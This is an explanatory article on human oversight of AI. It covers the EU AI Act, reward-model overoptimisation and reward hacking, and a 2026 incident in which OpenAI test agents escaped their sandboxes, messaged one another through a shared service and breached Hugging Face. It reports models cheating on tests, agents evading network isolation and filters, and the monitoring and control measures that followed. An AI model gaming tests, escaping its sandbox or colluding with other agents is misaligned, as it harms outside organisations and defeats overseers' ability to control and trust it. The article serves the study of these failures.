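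Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think an overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Fatigue and boredom weaken self-control, so an employer can help overseers maintain it by keeping shifts short or assigning a second person.

An organisation can also measure whether its supervisors are effective. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* suggests planting errors for reviewers to find, and recording how long they spend on each case and how often they override the machine. A high approval rate alone is ambiguous, because the machine may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. Whether reviewers catch the planted errors can help distinguish the two, as long as those errors resemble real ones.

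### Article 14 and Green's criticism

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
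- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

The measures must be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

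These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 14 would not apply directly to a car like Uber's, because the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate laws.

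The article's coverage of information, skill and the power to act is fairly good, but it does not mention time. It also calls for awareness of automation bias, and making people aware of the bias is much easier than making them able to resist it.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, raises the more basic objection that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that policies require of them. He examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He thinks they can make matters worse, because having a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame away from the agencies and companies that chose it.

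Arizona's rules illustrate his point. From 1 March 2018, the state required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe stop if its system failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to submit anything, so Uber didn't. The exemption probably made little difference in practice, since the state had no process for verifying the statements, but it meant that the state accepted a person in the seat as a substitute for evidence about the car.

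Defenders of oversight can reply that these are failures of badly designed oversight, and that people supervise machines well under the right conditions. Green's proposal is compatible with this, because he wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. The remaining disagreement is about how often anyone will find such evidence.

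### Recent studies of people supervising AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors notice a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases, with advice from a language model that they could consult or ignore. For one group, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so the awareness that Article 14 calls for did not protect them fully. But the study was small, and advice on real cases does not contain errors half the time.

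Combining software with human review has worked much better in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with software that rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. With the software, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. This method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to results from 2025. False alarms rose only from 1.4% to 1.5%. In results from 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the software group were later diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the lighter workload did much harm.

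Unlike Vasquez, the radiologists could take their time and looked at every scan themselves, and the software directed their attention to the difficult ones. But the trial compared supervised software with radiologists alone, so it did not measure how much the radiologists added to the software.

It also does not show whether radiologists will stay as good after years of working this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the cause was loss of skill, it happened far faster than Bainbridge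 feared, since she expected the first operators of automated plants to rely on their old skills and the problem to appear in the next generation. Her remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, and a clinic could do the same by switching the AI off for some examinations.

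## Reward models: what happens when an imperfect measure is optimised harder

Training a chatbot may require scores for millions of answers in a single run, far more than people can supply. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Developers then train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to write answers that score well.

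The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so some of its scores are wrong. If people often prefer longer answers because these contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then learns to ramble. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers have used reward models in training for years with good results, so this statement is too strong if taken literally. The practical question is how hard a developer can optimise a proxy before the results get worse.

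### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully for language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

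The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger $n$ means more optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. These curves fitted the gold score well:

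$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy's answers differ from those of the starting policy. A larger $a$ means the gold score rises faster at first, and a larger $b$ means the proxy's errors offset that gain sooner. Both values differ between the two methods.

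The researchers fitted the curves to data rather than deriving them from a theory, and the second curve fails very close to $d = 0$. But they chose the first after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

### A worked example

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the number of samples $n$ determines the distance $d$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b) = 2$, which takes about 150 samples, and falls back to zero at $d = a/b = 4$. If a better proxy halves $b$, the peak moves to $d = 4$ and is twice as high.

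| Samples | Distance $d$ | True gain, $b = 0.25$ | True gain, $b = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.81 | 1.84 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Optimising the same measure harder eventually does harm, though a better measure allows more optimisation before that happens. But nobody would generate 24 million answers to one question, so in this example best-of-n selection would waste computing power long before it undid all the benefit.

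Reinforcement learning can go much further, because its distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$, halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 2.7 to 20 and raises the peak gain from about 1.4 to 5. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

### What larger proxies and more data changed

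In the experiment, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons used more computing power but added no information about what the gold model preferred, and the gold score did not improve. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the score a lot.

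A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is only partly reassuring, because Gao and colleagues tried just two sizes and thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy. Stopping early works if the developer knows where the gold score peaks, but developers normally see only the proxy score, which keeps rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the finished system against fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts.

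The problem also remains when there is no separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted their results.

How far can more data move the peak? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory and measurements suggest that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

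$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieve would take a trillion. A plain $\log M$ fitted some of the data about as well, and then a million would be enough. Either way, data becomes a slow and expensive way to extend the range.

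But this limit applies to comparisons that people make in advance. Developers can also stop partway, collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ such rounds would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gain. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a single round would have lost all its gain by a distance of 7.4, but four rounds would still have a gain of about 5. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the first, which is probably optimistic. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round improves performance less than the one before.

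### When over-optimisation is inevitable

An imperfect measure need not cause harm however hard anyone optimises it. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow normal distributions and are independent. The expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

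If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent improvement is real, but the true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so their proxies must have had a different kind of error. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer held.

Rare, large scoring errors can also cause a decline in quality. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds ten standard deviations to its score. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 answers is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the highest-scoring of 100 is about 2.3 better. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is only about 1.4 better, because a set that large usually includes an answer that triggers the fault, and that answer scores highest whatever its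 quality.

In this example, some gain always remains because the search still picks the best of the faulty answers. With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a chance of finding an even larger error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the highest-scoring answers are eventually no better than average. A very high score is then much more likely to come from one enormous error than from exceptional quality. A penalty on KL divergence does not prevent this, because a policy can raise its average score by producing a few answers with enormous errors while otherwise hardly changing.

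Optimisation can make things worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with some power-law errors, quality among the top scores falls as the score rises. Real errors are seldom independent of quality, so Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that they are. They found that dependence does not change the kind of effect when quality and error both have light tails, but they constructed a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs.

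In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues considered all the policies a system could follow and asked when a proxy is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases. Hardly any real measure meets that condition. The result shows that a harmful policy with a good score exists, but a particular training run may never reach it, especially if the developer stops early or keeps correcting the measure.

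### Reward hacking in current models

For many tasks, developers have replaced reward models with automated checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that these checks allow much longer optimisation. But a test is still a proxy, and an AI agent can sometimes pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

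Training on a flawed test can teach a model to cheat instead of solving the problems. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models trained on coding problems in an environment they could game. Without a countermeasure, the models ended up cheating 99.9% and 78.9% of the time, and correctly solved less than 2% of a standard set of problems.

The effect of optimisation pressure is harder to isolate in commercial models, because they differ in many ways at once. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, which cheated at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a version of it with extra reinforcement learning, which cheated at a rate of 13.9% on the same test. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this suggestive evidence about one family of models and warns against inferring from such rates that larger models cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found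 no cheating on that test by Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the most successful models at the tasks.

For a while, though, newer models seemed to cheat more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of models passing SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The percentages are the share of passed tasks on which a model deliberately cheated at least once.

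| Developer | Earlier model | Next model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Often the model had found the official solution in the project's git history, its record of past changes. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so the exact figures do not rank them fairly. Still, the drop is too large to dismiss, and it occurred in models more capable than their predecessors.

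Other companies' models still cheat often. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also does private testing for AI developers, measured rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's figures of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, used a different test and found a similar pattern with higher rates: 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok.

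*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes reward hacking as a "structural consequence" of optimising proxies with capable models, and reports that reinforcement learning did not correct it. This is to be expected if the reward itself is flawed, since training harder on it only adds optimisation pressure. But the large differences between capable models suggest that how developers train them matters a great deal. These differences are also evidence against the stronger claim that systems based on optimisation cannot follow norms at all.

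### How capable was GPT-5.6 Sol?

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do, which regulators and developers need to know to choose its safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

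| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

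METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded instead, from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and from the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. To get a better measurement, METR needed long tasks that the model could not cheat on. Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much, because the main uncertainty was how to score the results.

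METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. METR said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

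That problem soon arose with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour from Astra as from Sol. It cautioned that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which limits what the result shows about their behaviour elsewhere. The SWE-Bench Pro result is harder to explain as concealment, because Luo and colleagues examined what the models did, including the commands they ran, and did not rely on the models' explanations. Astra also passed only 8 fewer tasks than Sol, although Sol had cheated on 71, so Astra seems to have done most of the work on that test honestly.

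### Repairing the measure

Some remedies keep the flawed reward but limit how training can change the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that training runs that ended in cheating changed direction more than clean ones. They therefore confined the updates to directions seen in a clean run, which delayed the cheating and preserved more of the models' mathematical ability.

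Another approach is to combine several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. As with the 27 versions of one program, the models may make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from the same data.

Baldo and colleagues keep correcting the measure during training. At intervals, a language model reads the policy's recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. They tried this on clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, the score kept rising but performance on outside tests eventually fell. With the penalties, training could continue longer and the final results were better. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits they had found did not make the penalties redundant.

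Correcting a flawed measure early may also help prevent bad behaviour outside the task. Fox News' *When AI cheats* describes research at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat in training also began to lie, hide its intentions and give dangerous advice. More varied training and penalties for cheating reduced this behaviour, with mixed success.

If the measure is a test, people can also fix it. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see how the first set was scored. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which one AI agent looked for ways to cheat on a test, another closed them, and a third checked that honest solutions still passed. On one set of programming tasks, this cut the success rate of cheating from 62% to zero.

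Such repairs are easy to get wrong. In one case, Luo and colleagues blocked the route a model had used to find the answer, and replaying the recorded attempt confirmed that the route no longer worked. Only when they ran new attempts did they discover that the same information was still available by another route, so they closed off the information itself. After the final repairs, none of the new attempts reached the information and every pass was honest, but they had tried this on only three cases.

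## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and safety analysis of the whole system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI learned that its agents had taken part. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, like the models that copied answers from a project's git history.

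The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to build a working attack on flawed software. OpenAI said in its 26 August technical report that it switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Instead, it relied on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet connection.

The agents still needed to install software, which they got from an internal service that many sandboxes shared. OpenAI was counting on the agents being isolated from the internet and from one another, but the shared service undermined both kinds of isolation. Agents used the service to leave messages for one another, and they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

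METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this was the work of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, also took part.

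OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators found that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. More optimisation pressure on tasks with no honest solution in reach led to more cheating.

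### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes during training and reached the internet | A team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they knew of |
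| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had just resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Set off another alert while attacking OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings before the breach. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. When it rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet realise how much the agents were cooperating.

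The delay also affected the research model, because OpenAI was training it during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. Agents that got the right result by forbidden means still earned reward, which made them more likely to try such means again. OpenAI's later review found that as training went on, agents probed off-limits systems more often and their unauthorised messages became more serious. By July the model had already learned this behaviour, and closing one route to the internet could not remove it.

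The account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report wanted investigators to have the access and independence that the NTSB has after a crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents and open the worst to independent study.

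### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the shared service from this research environment and began putting two independent layers of network isolation around risky tests. It extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, to training and testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds, and it plans to specify who may pause or stop a test.

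The repairs changed the structure, added control and clarified authority. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring and already knew the outcome of the incident.

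On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published this plan, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests.

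### Leveson's model of accidents

The July breach involved faulty parts, such as the shared service, which ordinary accident analysis is designed to find. But those faults do not explain why the test was still running three weeks after an alert that staff had correctly traced to it.

Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, later developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model for accidents like this. It treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be worked out from the reliability of each part. In this model, an accident happens when the system fails to stay within its safety constraints, which can happen even if every part does what its designer intended.

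STAMP describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers. For example, a regulator constrains a company, whose managers constrain its engineers, who constrain a machine. Each controller sends control actions down, gets feedback from below, and has a process model, which is its beliefs about what it controls. The Chernobyl operators' process model was badly wrong because nobody had told them that the emergency system depended on the number of rods in the core.

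Leveson counts a design feature that prevents a dangerous state as a control, along with observing a system and acting on it. Soviet engineers enforced the same constraint in three ways when they put absorbers back into the RBMKs, added fast shutdown rods and gave operators a display of the margin. On this view, structure and control are not opposites, because the structure determines what each controller can see, how quickly it can see it, and what it can change. But her STAMP model also supports part of the critics' case, because a controller in the wrong place or with the wrong information may fail however much authority it has.

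### How STPA works

STAMP comes with a method for finding hazards before an accident, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps.

Analysts begin by listing the losses that the people responsible refuse to accept, such as deaths or stolen data, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that causes a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. Analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, a requirement that the system stay out of that state.

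They then draw the control structure, with every controller, control action and feedback channel.

For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action, and earlier accidents provide examples of all of them:

- The controller does not act when it should. Chernobyl's rules required a shutdown on the morning of 25 April 1986, and the operators carried on.
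- The action itself creates the hazard, as the emergency button probably did the following night.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. Uber's operator steered away 0.02 seconds before impact.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water while the core still needed it.

Last, the analysts look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. A controller may make a bad decision despite having good information, or a reasonable decision based on late or false information. A correct command may never reach the machine, or the machine may not respond to it as expected.

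### What analysts found when they applied it to AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to list ways people might lose control of an AI system. It considers the simplest structure, a human controller supervising a system that contains one AI. The controller may react too slowly, underestimate what the AI can do, or depend on it so much that shutting it down seems too disruptive. A controller who reacts too slowly has to predict what the system will do, which is hard when the system is complex and thinks faster than the controller.

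They also draw a hopeful analogy with a chief executive, who already uses layers of management to control an organisation of thousands of people that is in some ways much more intelligent than he is. They do not push the analogy far, because an AI's speed and ability to deceive at scale may make it a different kind of problem.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary AI company, based on the safety documents of real companies, that uses a coding agent on its own software. In one unsafe control action the paper describes, the oversight team shuts the agent down only after it has done damage. The team may have seen the danger but waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

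They derive the requirement that oversight must detect and stop a safety-relevant action faster than the AI can carry it out. Written as times, this is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first detectable sign to the harm. OpenAI's timeline shows how far it was from meeting this in July. After the service was rebuilt, agents first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came about 276 hours after that first contact with the internet.

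Under the new rules, notifying staff and deciding whether to pause should take at most about an hour. That would fit easily into 76 hours, but not into some of the later stages. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's access credentials for other agents to use only 26 minutes after first obtaining confidential data from the company. An alarm at the start of the break-in would have been too late to prevent this, so the new monitoring has to catch the earlier signs.

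If oversight cannot be fast enough, Carlucci and colleagues would slow the agent down or hold back its output until someone has checked it. This changes the other side of the inequality, as halving the growth rate did in the example of the unstable quantity $x$. It also sacrifices some of the speed that companies use agents for.

The published documents allow someone at the company to authorise wider use of a model before an audit is complete, but they give nobody the corresponding power to narrow its use. They mention an ability to pause or restrict a model without specifying who holds it. Companies may have people with this power, but outsiders cannot check.

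The other finding is that the same policies shape the developers' work, the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring. If managers gradually relax these policies because alerts are annoying and reviews are slow, all four safeguards weaken together. This would be a common-cause failure that develops over months without any part breaking.

### The four steps applied to the breach

What follows is our own reading of OpenAI's timeline, not a published analysis.

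The losses to prevent were harm to outsiders, loss of control over OpenAI's own computers, and meaningless test scores. The main hazard was that an agent with weakened safeguards could act on systems outside its test.

The agents are at the bottom of the control structure. The sandboxes and network controls are above them, followed by the researchers who ran the test, the security staff on call, and the company's leaders. Security tools sent alerts upwards, but the agents' written reasoning seems to have provided hardly any warning. An accurate diagram would also have needed a line from the shared service to every sandbox, to show that 1,200 supposedly separate agents were connected through it.

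| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the breach |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | On 27 June, staff advise that the test need not stop |
| Creates the hazard | OpenAI gives separate tests access to one shared service |
| Too late | OpenAI stops the test on 20 July, nine days after agents first got into Hugging Face |
| Ends too soon | Testing resumes on 7 July, before the leaders in charge understand the message board |

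The breach also includes each kind of causal scenario. The staff who responded on 27 June had good information, since they had found both the message board and its link to the test. They may have assumed that a hacking test would set off hacking alarms, although OpenAI does not give their reason. In early July, the leaders lacked information that other employees had. Later that month, a shutdown order failed to reach everything it should have. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down every version of the research model's family, but it found another on 29 July. After the repairs of 6 July, the agents found a different way out within two days.

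Only the last of these depended much on how capable the agents were. More safeguards of the same kind, such as extra sandboxes connected to the same service, would not have helped. More authority might have helped a little. OpenAI was able to stop the test, but its plan to specify who makes that decision suggests that employees were unsure whose job it was.

Leveson warns against fixing only the event that triggered an accident while leaving the organisation unchanged. OpenAI made this kind of repair in early July, when it closed the flaws that staff had found and restarted the tests. The agents still had the same shared service and unsolvable tasks, and still tended to work together.

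### Is safety a property of the model?

The breach bears on an older dispute about where developers and regulators should look for safety. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harmful part of a fraudulent email is often the link the sender adds later. They concluded that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, for example in email filters.

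The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed that context matters, but thought a model's own traits can make harm more or less likely, so it can be reasonable to regulate the model.

Evidence from the breach suggests that both the context and the model matter. When OpenAI reran the same models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, it found that this change in context could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, the research model did most of the damage in July, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was a similar size and worked under similar conditions. This comparison is rough because we don't know how many agents ran on each model. One agent also refused to join in and called what another was doing malicious.

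OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames both the models' actions, which it calls misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and flaws in shared infrastructure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* summarises OpenAI as concluding that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Even if each agent behaves much better, the whole system may still be at risk. Suppose that half of 1,200 agents would attack infrastructure under test conditions, and that better instructions cut this to 0.5%. On average, six agents would still attack, and if they acted independently, the chance that none did would be only about 1 in 400. One attacker could be enough to put the system at risk if it can share what it has found with the others. A developer therefore also has to change how the agents are connected.

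O'Keefe's side has the stronger case when a company can't control the system around its model. If the company releases the model for anyone to download, for example, other people choose the instructions, tools and monitoring. Anything the company wants to guarantee then has to be built into the model, and even that may not last, because users can retrain it.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

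Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro focused on the model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the case as unusually clear and open, but did not think it could justify using the model. They could not tell whether the "model" included its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal" use meant use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not published a model of the system or its surroundings, which STPA's second step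 would have produced.

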